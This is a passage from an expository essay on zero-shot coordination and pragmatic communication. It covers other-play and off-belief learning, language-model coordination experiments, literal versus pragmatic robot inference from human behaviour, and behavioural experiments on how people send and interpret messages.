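| Off-belief learning from a random base | Removes the barrier | 5 |

Hu and colleagues ran every method in the table except other-play, whose choice follows from its objective. Swapping cat with dog while leaving the light alone is a symmetry of the game, so other-play pairs a plan that uses the light with its opposite half the time. The swap does no harm once the barrier is gone, because Bob then names what he sees.

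Under off-belief learning, Bob reasons that a random Alice would turn on the light equally often for either animal. Naming an animal is then worth 0 on average, so he gives up. Alice expects 0.5 from either use of the light, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it. The method in the second row assumes that Bob's later moves are random too. Removing the barrier would then earn −5 + (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about −4.8, so Alice ends the game. Removing the barrier is worthwhile under off-belief learning because the method assumes random play only for past moves.

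A prior agreement would be worth 5 points here. If Alice and Bob share a code with probability p, and Bob always acts on the light, the expected payoff of using the code is 10p − 10(1 − p). This is higher than the payoff from removing the barrier only if p is above 0.75.

The early large-scale tests used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have a limited supply of hints. The maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues reported these averages in 2021:

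| Method | With training partner | With separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-belief learning, random base | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, repeated four times | 24.10 | 23.76 |

The self-play agents had a different network design, so their row is not strictly comparable, but the gap between 23.97 and 2.52 is very large. In the last row, each round of training used the previous policy as its base. After the extra rounds, agents again inferred why a partner gave a hint, and agents from separate runs could still interpret one another's hints.

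### When strangers already share a language

If the light were replaced with two free messages, the spoken words "cat" and "dog", two English speakers who had never met would say the right word and earn 10. If other-play treats the words as interchangeable sounds, it still has Alice give up 5 to remove the barrier. Other-play is meant for strangers, but here it seems to ignore the word meanings that most strangers share.

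In their 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues set such associations aside, including the landmarks where two friends who lost each other in New York might both go. They wanted to know what agents can achieve from the structure of a game alone. Other-play takes the set of symmetries as an input, so a modeller can also include the language in the game. A relabelling then has to move each word together with the thing it names.

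This changes the result in the valve game, where other-play now selects the plain code. A code can be written as a permutation c, where the foreman says sentence c(s) when valve s needs turning. Relabelling valves and sentences together by g turns c into g c g⁻¹. The plain code is the identity permutation, which no relabelling changes, so it keeps its payoff of 1. The shifted code is a cycle through all four valves, and relabelling turns it into any of the six such cycles with equal probability. In each state, the partner's cycle agrees with the foreman's with probability 1/3, so the average payoff is 1/3 − 2 · (2/3) = −1.

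The reply is incomplete. With only two words, the reversed code is also unchanged by every joint relabelling, so "cat" for cat ties with "dog" for cat, just as repeating tied with switching. The problem is more serious if the agents can also tell the valves apart by position or colour. Then only the trivial relabelling leaves the game unchanged, so other-play becomes ordinary self-play and no longer excludes any of the 24 codes.

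Off-belief learning offers a better answer. Suppose the foreman speaks plainly under the base policy. The worker then interprets "turn valve 1" as if a plain speaker had said it, and turns valve 1. The foreman expects this and names the right valve. For small enough T, the result is arbitrarily close to the plain code, however many labels the agents share. But the shifted code is now excluded by the common language, which enters through the base policy. So for strangers who share a language, requiring independent reasoning leads back to theories like Blume's.

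### Signals that strangers can work out

Two people can sometimes arrive at the same code independently without relying on literal meaning. In an earlier example, valve 3 needed turning nine times in ten, and the foreman could whistle or stay silent. Suppose whistling takes a small effort ε. If silence means "turn valve 3" and a whistle means "leave the valves alone", the expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1ε. With the meanings reversed, it is 0.9 − 0.9ε. Two strangers who know the probabilities and the effort can both identify the better scheme, although silence has no literal meaning. This reasoning does not settle the timing code, because swapping "early" and "late" gives another code that is just as good.

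In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on two games with signals of this kind. In one, Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline. Alice, standing above, can see which it is but can only jump or stay put. A rational Alice would jump only if the lever released a trampoline, so her jump tells Bob to pull it. Several models found this solution by reasoning about the rules, whereas widely used learning algorithms usually settle on never jumping.

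In the other game, one player points to a card in a partner's hand by showing a card of their own. Suppose the partner holds a red circle and a blue square, and the first player holds a red circle and a green triangle. Showing the triangle should mean the blue square, because showing the red circle would have been the obvious way to indicate the partner's red circle. Models that chose each move as they played matched human scores on such problems, but models that wrote a complete program in advance did poorly.

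### Language models as strangers

The same study found that language models often rely on arbitrary codes. Hayler and colleagues told the models how scoring worked and that their partners would be developed independently. In Cat and Dog, programs written by five models averaged 9.75 when one program played both parts, but −0.51 when programs by different models played together. Removing the barrier every time would have earned 5. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each described its choice as the usual or natural one.

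More capable models were not reliably better at removing the barrier. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at its lowest reasoning effort, but did so 74% of the time at its highest. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it 6% and 11% of the time, respectively, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy reduced its rate from about 75% to 5%, but the copies did not agree on a code either.

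Shared word associations helped in some games and hurt in others. In a game called Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds one of two cards and can use a move to signal which one to the second player. A safe move earns 8 and a successful signal earns 10. In a version with two equally good codes, programs by different models averaged 9.53, because nearly all of them matched the letters of the moves to the numbers of the cards in order. In the original version, the payoffs favour the opposite matching. The models split between the two matchings, and the average fell to 6.48. Alphabetical order is also a fragile basis for a code because it can change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

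Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models a short written instruction to avoid any signal or role that they could swap for an equivalent one, which is the idea behind other-play. In Cat and Dog, all 16 pairings of four models then scored exactly 5, though with only five games per pairing. The average for programs by different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46.

The principle also suppressed useful codes. In Tiny Hanabi with two good codes, it lowered the average score from 9.53 to 7.10. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, players can discover a code in the first few rounds and use it afterwards. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the principle. With it, they averaged 50, because they gave up points in every round to reveal the answer. Hayler and colleagues expect off-belief learning with a random base to fail in the same way, since it discards any convention the players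 have just formed.

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, reject avoiding conventions. They consider other-play unrealistic for human partners, who often bring habits from earlier interactions. Their agents train with some partners that know only one convention and others that can adapt to several, but not all. To find out which kind of partner it has, an agent first tries a more valuable convention, then falls back on the partner's own if the partner does not follow.

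In a game of 20 rounds in which each convention had a different value, the better of their two versions scored 52.6 with adaptable partners, against 48.1 for the best rival method. With partners who knew only one convention, it scored 36.6 against 37.4, because it used three to six rounds to test them. Across all their games with unequal conventions, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10 to 50% with adaptable partners and losses of up to 5% with fixed ones. They did not compare their method with other-play. The testing resembles how Haller and Crawford's players accept an inferior choice early to create a precedent. It takes several rounds, so it is not available to a foreman who can say only one sentence.

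## What happens when the assumption about the other side is wrong

A foreman who can say only one sentence has to decide whether to use a code without first finding out whether the worker knows it. In the second valve example, the foreman can name only valves 1 and 2, and the timing code uses a late sentence to mean "add two". Suppose the worker knows this code with probability p and otherwise takes every sentence literally. The code earns 1 with a worker who knows it and −½ with a literal one, so its expected payoff is

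p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−½) = 1.5p − 0.5.

The foreman gets ½ with either worker by speaking plainly and early, because the code changes only the meaning of late sentences. The code is therefore worth using only if p is above 2/3.

Another code does less badly when the worker takes instructions literally. In this code, silence means "turn valve 3", and a late "turn valve 1" means "turn valve 4". A worker who knows the code always turns the right valve, as with the timing code. A literal worker does nothing after silence, so the payoff with that worker is ¼ · (1 + 1 + 0 − 2) = 0. The expected payoff is therefore p, which beats plain speech once p is above ½ and beats the timing code for every p below 1.

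The worker has a similar problem. Suppose the foreman uses the timing code with probability q, and otherwise speaks literally, choosing at random whether to speak early or late. After a late "turn valve 1", the foreman means valve 3 with probability 2q/(1 + q) and valve 1 with probability (1 − q)/(1 + q). Since the worker should turn a valve only if it is the intended one with probability at least 2/3, the worker should take late sentences literally if q is below 1/5 and add two to the valve number if q is above 1/2. Between those values, the worker should ignore late sentences.

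### A ranking of mistakes

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which kind of mismatch does more damage. They consider a robot that watches a human in order to learn what the human wants, which makes the human the sender and the robot the receiver. Their model has two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- **The literal human, H₀,** pursues the goal as though nobody were learning from it.
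- **The literal robot, R₀,** is a best response to H₀.
- **The pedagogic human, H₁,** does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
- **The pragmatic robot, R₁,** is a best response to H₁. Milli and Dragan call this robot pedagogic too.

The condition on H₁ is weaker than a best response, so it covers people who teach imperfectly. In any game with a shared utility U, the four pairs then have the ranking

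U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is a best response to H₁, the second because H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀, and the third because R₀ is a best response to H₀. Of the two mismatched pairs, (H₁, R₀) therefore does at least as well as (H₀, R₁). This means a robot that takes a teacher literally never does worse than one that finds lessons in the behaviour of someone who wasn't teaching.

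Milli and Dragan illustrate the four pairs with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both humans keep to the pavement.

Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely at first. When the human takes the pavement, the literal robot lowers its probability that the grass is fine from 1/2 to 1/3. The pragmatic robot lowers it to 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were fine. The loss is the squared difference between the robot's final probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the grass is fine and 0 if not.

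| Human | Robot | Average loss if the grass is fine | Loss if it is off limits | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 1/9 | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |

A robot that interprets a person's behaviour literally learns too little when the person is trying to teach it, while a robot that interprets behaviour pragmatically infers too much when the person isn't teaching and, for example, just preferred the pavement that day.

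The choice of which robot to build depends on how common each kind of human is, as well as on the ranking. In this example, the pragmatic robot's loss is 0.056 lower than the literal robot's with a pedagogic human and 0.083 higher with a literal one. The pragmatic robot therefore has the lower expected loss if more than 60% of humans are pedagogic.

The theorem also applies only to strategies on a ladder that starts from a literal human, so it does not rank arbitrary codes. In the second valve example, a foreman who uses the timing code with a literal worker gets −½, while a plain foreman with a worker who adds two to late sentences gets −¼. Taking the sender literally is therefore the worse mistake in this example. The proof's second step fails here because the timing code is no improvement on plain speech when the worker is literal.

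Within a ladder, the result depends less on literalness than it first appears to, because the same proof works for any two neighbouring levels, such as H₅ and H₆ in place of H₀ and H₁. Wherever the human is on the ladder, it is safer for a robot to assume one level of reasoning too few than one too many.

### People who were asked to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people for a 2016 study. Each participant moved across a grid of tiles to a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe.

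One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. People in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to circle over safe tiles.

Each robot watched the routes, worked out the probability of each reward function and guessed the likeliest. The literal robot assumed that people follow the Boltzmann model. The pragmatic robot assumed that people also value each increase in the literal robot's confidence in the right answer. From most to least accurate, the pairs came out as follows:

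| Rank | Robot | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Literal | Asked to teach |
| 2 | Pragmatic | Asked to teach |
| 3 | Literal | Acting for themselves |
| 4 | Pragmatic | Acting for themselves |

The difference between the two mismatched pairs, in the first and last rows, was statistically significant and in the direction the theorem predicts. The difference between the top two rows was not significant. The data therefore don't establish that a literal robot is better with teachers, but the pragmatic robot showed no advantage with them, even though it was designed for them.

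According to the theorem, the top two rows should be in the opposite order. The theorem assumes that the pragmatic robot is a best response to the person it watches, but this robot was a best response only to a model of that person. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one.

Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people who try to teach sometimes act literally. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people acting for themselves, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. In a simulated population with 70% pedagogic humans, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also simulated people who switch between the two styles from one move to the next. When everyone acted literally half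 the time, the proportion that best fitted the whole group, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time. When the proportion was estimated separately for each person, it was right 90% of the time.

They acknowledge that this explains only part of the result, because the simulated pragmatic robot stayed ahead of the literal one even after losing ten points. Real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

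Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people may not fix the problem. Milli and Dragan tried the half-and-half mixture, which predicted people's moves far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring goals from it, using an example with nine observations of people who have one of two goals. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the other does, but gives the nine correct goals a joint probability of only 1/8, compared with 4/27 for the other.

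That example is a little artificial. It assumes that the two goals are equally common, although one occurs twice as often in the data, and the rival model's errors happen to cancel this mistake. With the right proportions, the better predictor would also reach 4/27. The general point is still sound, because a model can be badly wrong about details of behaviour that are irrelevant to inferring a person's goal. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, uses the same study to defend treating human behaviour as roughly rational pursuit of a goal, even when the human may be teaching.

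A robot could also start out undecided and work out how each person teaches. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that sorts screws into short and long after a human points to one short screw. Some humans choose a short screw close to the boundary, which is very informative, and others choose any short screw at random. A robot that updated its beliefs about both the boundary and the human's habit made fewer errors over repeated rounds than robots that always assumed the same habit. It did so even when 90% of the humans had one habit and the robot started with equal belief in each.

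In these simulations, every human had one of the two habits the robot considered. Neither of Milli and Dragan's models fitted their participants well, which may be why a mixture of the two did not help. Learning a person's habits also takes time. After a single round, Losey and O'Malley's adaptive robot did no better than one that assumed a fixed mixture.

### A robot that nobody can redirect

The literal robot also has a weakness. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) demonstrate it in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* using an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. The two are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks already form a small tower. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The low shape needs both of these blocks beside the tower, and the tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. Each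 correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 1.

Let b be the robot's initial probability that the human wants the low shape. A literal human who wants that shape has to put the third block beside the tower. One who wants the tall shape can begin with either position and chooses each half the time. If the third block goes beside the tower, the literal robot's probability for the low shape becomes

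b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is the same inference as in the grass example, with the block beside the tower in place of the pavement. The formula already assumes a perfectly rational human, so the human cannot raise the robot's belief any further by choosing more carefully.

With b = 0.25, the cap is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. A human who wants the low shape puts a block beside the tower, but the robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts its own block on top. If the human had started on top, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and placed its block beside the tower, so they build the tall shape either way. The same happens whenever b is below 1/3, because the cap is then below ½.

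Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with one more round of reasoning. They imagine a human who expects a literal robot to make occasional mistakes, again following the Boltzmann model. With b = 0.25 and β = 1 for the robot, a human who wants the tall shape can work out the following:

| Human's block | Chance that the robot spoils the tall shape | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the tower | 0.40 | 1.20 |
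| On top | 0.12 | 1.76 |

This human prefers to start on top, while a human who wants the low shape still starts beside the tower. A pragmatic robot that knows this can identify the goal from where the human places the block. If the human is perfectly rational and places the block beside the tower, the robot becomes certain that the goal is the low shape, however unlikely that shape seemed before.

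They prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of strategies under two conditions. Each goal must have opening moves that are best for that goal and no other, and the human must lose no reward by signalling with them. The human and robot then get as much reward as they would if the robot had known the goal from the start. Checking the conditions and finding the strategies takes time proportional to the product of the number of goals, the number of human actions and the number of robot actions, which avoids the heavy planning that assistance games usually need. The second condition is demanding. In the earlier game with paperclips and staples, the human gave up 0.02 to signal, so the theorem would not apply there.

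The block-building results come from calculations, not from experiments with people. As the human becomes more rational, the pragmatic robot's belief in the low shape rises past ½ and approaches certainty, while the literal robot's stays under the cap. With b = 0.25 and β = 1 for the imagined robot, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulas give the pragmatic robot a belief of about 0.86 after a block beside the tower if the human's β is 5. If the human's β is 1, the belief is about 0.40, and the human can't redirect the pragmatic robot either.

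The human's preference for starting on top also depends on the imagined robot being fallible. If that robot never made mistakes, a human who wanted the tall shape would get 2 from either opening and would have no reason to signal.

### Whether the two papers conflict

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan directly. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and therefore gives people more control over the outcome. The payoffs in the block example, with b = 0.25, allow a comparison:

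| Human | Robot | Payoff if the human wants the low shape | Average payoff if the human wants the tall shape | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

The overall averages follow Milli and Dragan's ranking exactly, so the two papers do not contradict each other. Milli and Dragan take people's behaviour as given and compare average results. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask what people could achieve if they chose their actions well. With a literal robot, a human who wants the low shape gets 0 whatever they do. With a pragmatic robot, a literal human who wants the tall shape gets it only half the time, but could get it every time by starting on top.

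Control therefore matters most when people use the same robot repeatedly and can learn from bad results. Even without such learning, the pragmatic robot does better on average here if more than a third of humans are pedagogic, because it gains 0.5 with a pedagogic human and loses 0.25 with a literal one. In the grass example, the threshold is 60%.

The block example is weaker evidence for pragmatic inference than it looks. The pragmatic robot puts its block beside the tower whatever the human has done, because both shapes need at least one block there. A robot that ignored the human and always did this would earn the same reward. The human controls the outcome because the robot predictably leaves the deciding block to them. This is close to Milli and Dragan's suggestion that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach.

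### Senders who cannot tell which receiver they have

So far, each side has followed a strategy that may not fit the other's. *Communication frictions and equilibrium pragmatics* instead includes the sender's uncertainty about the receiver in the game. The sender knows that the receiver is naive with probability q and otherwise rational, and chooses a strategy that takes both possibilities into account.

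The sender describes a situation by combining simple statements, such as "Mike is a game theorist" and "Mike is not a poet". Both sides earn v if the receiver identifies the situation correctly, and longer descriptions cost both of them more. A naive receiver picks the likeliest situation that fits the words. If game theorists and poets are both rare, the most efficient way to talk without misleading anyone is:

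| Mike is | Description |
|---|---|
| Both | "Mike is a game theorist and a poet" |
| Only a game theorist | "Mike is a game theorist" |
| Only a poet | "Mike is a poet" |
| Neither | Silence |

A naive receiver who hears "Mike is a poet" assumes that he isn't a game theorist, because few people are. A rational receiver reaches the same conclusion by reasoning that the sender would have said so if he were one.

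The main result is that if C < qv, each description stands for the most likely situation that fits its words in every equilibrium with the highest payoff. Here C is the extra cost of the longest description over one with a single statement. Under this condition, a sender whose words misled naive receivers would do better by switching to a full description, which would cost at most C more and would gain v with probability q.

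Suppose v = 10 and each statement costs 1. With two possible statements, C is 1, so the condition holds if more than 10% of receivers are naive. At 5%, the condition fails, and the sender does better by saying "Mike is not a game theorist" when Mike is both a game theorist and a poet. Using one fewer statement saves 1, while misleading naive receivers loses only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Rational receivers understand the sentence because the sender uses it for nothing else. If there are no naive receivers, there are always some best equilibria that contradict the ordinary meaning of words, for much the same reason as in the permutation argument.

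Misunderstandings can also be part of efficient communication when nobody is naive. In *Pragmatic Ambiguity and Rational Miscommunication*, Suzuki (2021) studied agents who judge the context fairly accurately but not perfectly. On average, they do better with short sentences that they occasionally misread than with longer ones that they never misread.

The possibility that the worker is literal has a similar effect on the foreman's codes. In the first valve game, where there is a sentence for every valve, suppose the worker is literal with probability q and otherwise knows whichever code the foreman uses. The plain code still earns 1. The shifted code earns (1 − q) − 2q = 1 − 3q, and the other 22 codes also earn less when the worker is literal. The 24 codes tie when q is 0, but the plain code is the best for any q above 0.

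Some codes in the second valve game survive the same doubt. The code that uses silence for valve 3 earns 1 − q, which is more than the ½ from plain speech as long as q is below ½. A small chance of meeting a literal worker therefore rules out the shifted code, but a code that makes up for missing sentences is still worth using until literal workers are quite common. The calculation assumes that all the non-literal workers know the code, so it does not show how strangers could settle on one.

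## How people and language models interpret instructions

The choice between a code and plain speech depends on how many workers take sentences literally, which experimenters can measure. Their results are also relevant to a second dispute, over which of the two assumptions better describes real senders and receivers. In most of the experiments, paid volunteers play communication games much like the foreman's, and in a few, language models do similar tasks.

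### Learning a code from scratch

If a message means whatever both sides expect it to mean, people should be able to give meaning to a message that has none. *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games* (Blume, DeJong and colleagues, 1998) tested this with groups of six senders and six receivers. In each of 20 rounds, every sender learned which of two equally likely states had come up and sent the message A or B to a random receiver, who picked one of two actions. If the action was right for the state, both players had a 70% chance of winning a dollar. Otherwise they got nothing. Everyone could see which messages senders had used for each state in earlier rounds.

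The letters themselves gave little help. A might suggest the first state or the first action, and the experimenters had arranged the payoffs so that these two did not go together. The later survey by Blume and colleagues gives the averages for 15 groups:

| Round | Pairs in which the receiver took the right action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 15 | 88% |
| 20 | 95% |

The groups began at chance level, and by the last round 11 of the 15 made no mistakes. In three other groups, the experimenters gave each participant a private set of labels for the messages, so nobody could rely on an association between a letter and a state. Those groups also began at chance level, and every pair succeeded in round 20.

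The groups settled on arbitrary codes that were optimal pairs, which supports the fully rational assumption as an account of where people end up. The result does not support it as an account of what strangers do at first, because for most of the 20 rounds the groups communicated with partial success and were not in any equilibrium. Blume and colleagues point out that the groups could have been faster if everyone had looked up which message senders had used most often for the first state, kept it for that state, and used the other message for the second. Haller and Crawford's players would exploit such a precedent as soon as they had one.

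Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *David Lewis in the Lab*, made the task harder by showing players only the history of their own pair, not the whole group's. With two equally likely states, about 80% of pairs succeeded by round 60, averaged over four sessions. When one state was much more likely than the other, no full code emerged in four of eight sessions, probably because a receiver who always guesses the more likely state already does well. With three equally likely states, a full code emerged in only three of ten sessions. There are two possible codes for two states, six for three and 24 for four, so a foreman and a worker who started from meaningless sounds would probably need even longer.

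Keeping the same partner does not guarantee success either. In an experiment by Selten and Warglien, which Blume and colleagues also describe, pairs spent 60 rounds assigning strings of letters to geometric figures and arrived at a common code in 42% of cases. Pairs did better when one person led and the other adapted, which would suit a foreman and a worker.

People who already speak the same language build codes on top of it. Weber and Camerer asked pairs to identify pictures of offices as fast as they could, with the same payoff for both partners. One pair began with a long description of three people looking at charts on computer screens, and ended up saying "PowerPoint". Another pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor who had taught them both. After 20 rounds, the experimenters merged the pairs, and a newcomer who had never heard of Rao could not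 follow. The merged groups were slower at first and did not regain their old speed in ten further rounds. A newcomer would not understand the timing code in the valve example either.

Some codes are easier to arrive at because they pay better. De Jaegher, Rosenkranz and Weitzel had pairs play a game in which one of two states was more likely and the sender could send a single meaningless message or stay silent. When the message cost a little, players came to use silence for the more likely state in most rounds. This is the efficient code, and the one that suits a whistling foreman. Most pairs did the same when the message was free, although less consistently. The reverse code would then have paid just as well, so payoffs alone do not explain the choice. People may already have a habit of leaving the usual case unsaid.

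### Too much truth and too much trust

Other experiments use messages that already have a meaning. In most of them, the sender and the receiver want somewhat different things, so the results apply only indirectly to agents with a shared utility. They are still useful because a receiver who takes a biased sender literally loses money, which makes literal interpretation easy to detect.

*Evolution of Communication with Partial Common Interest* (Blume, DeJong and colleagues, 2001) compared groups that had meaningless messages with groups that had the numbers 1 to 5, which matched the receiver's five actions and so read as recommendations. Each group of twelve played 20 rounds in which senders' and receivers' interests agreed, then 40 in which they partly conflicted. Senders passed on information with both kinds of message, but they distinguished the states more cleanly with the numbers. Even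 after dozens of rounds, some receivers still followed recommendations, as a literal receiver would, when they could infer from the recommendation that another action would have paid them more.

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) measured senders' truthfulness and receivers' trust separately. Their main sessions had 92 participants, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles. One player, the sender, saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent another, the receiver, a message of the form "The number I received is 5". The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the secret number. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the secret number by an amount *d*.

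In the table, truth is the correlation between the secret number and the message, and trust is the correlation between the message and the receiver's choice. The predictions come from the most informative equilibrium.

| *d* | Truth, predicted | Truth, observed | Trust, predicted | Trust, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
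| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |

Senders became less truthful as *d* rose, and receivers believed them less, as the theory predicts. But both correlations were higher than predicted in every row except the first, where interests almost coincide and the predicted correlation is already the maximum. At *d* = 4, babbling is the only equilibrium. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have earned an average of 71.6 points a round, while the receivers who listened earned 65.8. In a session of 31 rounds at *d* = 4, Cai and Wang found no sign that people learned to be more cautious.

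They also sorted the 32 people in that session by the steps of the level-k model, and about three quarters of them each fitted one type. Only two senders told the truth. Eight asked for the number they wanted the receiver to choose, which is the best reply to someone who believes them. According to the survey by Blume and colleagues, most of the receivers reasoned at least two steps beyond believing the message. So relatively few people were literal all the time, although a common language anchored the whole group's behaviour.

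Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, ran a similar game with 60 students at the California Institute of Technology. The secret number was between 1 and 5, and the sender's bias was 0, 1 or 2. The players share a utility when the bias is 0, so those rounds are direct evidence. With five numbers and five messages, 5! = 120 codes earn the maximum, but senders almost always named the actual number, and the correlations for truth and trust were 0.93 and 0.92. Nobody had to learn this code over 20 rounds, as the groups with A and B did. Assuming a literal receiver or a common language predicts this result, but equilibrium alone does not.

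With a bias of 2, equilibrium predicts no communication, but the correlations were 0.34 and 0.58. Of the 17 senders in the main version of the experiment, one was consistently truthful, four were one step beyond that, three were two steps beyond it, four followed the equilibrium strategy, four gave the best reply to what receivers were actually doing, and one fitted no type. The ten senders whose eyes Wang and colleagues tracked spent about five times as long looking at the payoffs for the actual number as at those for any other number. The receiver did not know the number, so a fully rational sender would have had to consider what each message would suggest across all five numbers. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that senders find it hard to set aside what they know.

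*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) repeated the experiment with Taiwanese participants and again found that senders revealed more than they should in equilibrium. When the same people played a version with only three states, their behaviour was closer to equilibrium and more of the senders reasoned two steps ahead. How deeply people reason therefore depends partly on how complicated the game is.

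People who trust a biased sender will probably also trust one who wants what they want. But this trust may be a habit from ordinary life, where people's interests mostly agree and taking others at their word works well. It doesn't necessarily mean that receivers can't look beyond a message's literal meaning when there is more to find.

### Reading more into a description than it states

Psychologists study this with reference games, in which a receiver has to work out which of several objects a speaker means. Suppose there is a green square, a green triangle and a third object that is not green. The speaker can say "green" or "triangle" but has no message that means "square". The speaker says "green", and the receiver divides 100 points among the objects according to how likely the speaker is to mean each one.

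A literal receiver gives 50 points each to the square and the green triangle. A pragmatic receiver puts most or all of them on the square, because a speaker who meant the triangle could have said so. *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages* (Mayn, Duff and colleagues, 2025) reports that most participants favour the square if they believe the speaker is rational. It cites Frank and Goodman's original experiment (2012) and Franke and Degen's (2016), among others.

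This is evidence against a purely literal receiver, but a close overall fit between people's answers and a pragmatic model would add little to it. In the earlier example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, the literal and pragmatic listeners agree completely about "green" and "circle". For "blue" and "square", the literal listener's split is 50 to 50 and the pragmatic listener's is 60 to 40. Over all four words, their predictions have a correlation of 0.99. An experiment can therefore separate the two models only by using the ambiguous messages and measuring the answers precisely.

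Mayn and colleagues wanted to know what people do when the speaker has no intentions at all. They told participants that the messages came from a simple computer program, "basic message picker", which chooses at random among the messages that are true of an object. The right answer is then neither 50 nor 100. The program always says "green" for the square, because it has no other true message, but says "green" for the triangle only half the time. If both objects are equally likely at first, the probability of the square is

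1 / (1 + ½) = 2/3.

The analysis covered 79 people. At least 65% gave the literal answer of about 50 in every part of the experiment. In the first part, just one person consistently gave an answer near 67. The experimenters then trained about half of the participants by having them mark every message that was true of each object. These people got the marking 95% right, so they knew what else the program could have said, but few of them used that knowledge. Only three answered near 67 in the second part, compared with two of the untrained participants.

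The result counts against both assumptions. Participants read the message literally, but a fully rational receiver with correct beliefs about this speaker would not have. Even Milli and Dragan's literal robot would have answered 2/3, because it chooses the best response to a human who is not trying to teach it. Pragmatic reading therefore seems to come from thinking about what a speaker is trying to do, rather than from calculating probabilities over alternative messages, as in the Rational Speech Act model. People who have no reason to think about the speaker's aims seem to read literally.

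People sometimes take messages from other people literally too. In another study from 2025, which Mayn and colleagues summarise, people were more likely to take an ambiguous message literally if they thought it came from a child rather than an adult. Participants differed a good deal, apparently because they disagreed about how well children reason.

### Words that rely on a shared goal

Senders can also rely on the receiver to consider what would be best for both of them. In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025) tested whether senders do this, in an experiment first presented at a workshop in 2021. They used the answers of 21 students, who played the sender on a grid with five coloured shapes, one of which was the target. The student could walk to the target or send the receiver a single word for a colour or a shape. Reaching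 the target earned 40 cents, and each step by either player cost 5 cents.

Suppose the target is a circle near the receiver, and there is also a purple circle elsewhere. The word "circle" fits both. But if a barrier puts the purple circle far from the receiver, the sender would have fetched it herself if it had been the target, so "circle" must mean the nearby one.

Students used this kind of word in 91% of the simpler rounds when the barrier was on the receiver's side and in 77% when it was on their own. They also took about 31% less time to decide. Yun and colleagues compared them with a simulated sender who weighed the costs and rewards but expected an effectively literal receiver, one who would choose among all the matching items without regard to distance. The simulated sender never used the word when the barrier was on the receiver's side, because a literal receiver might take the long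 walk. It used the word 17.5% of the time when the barrier was on its own side.

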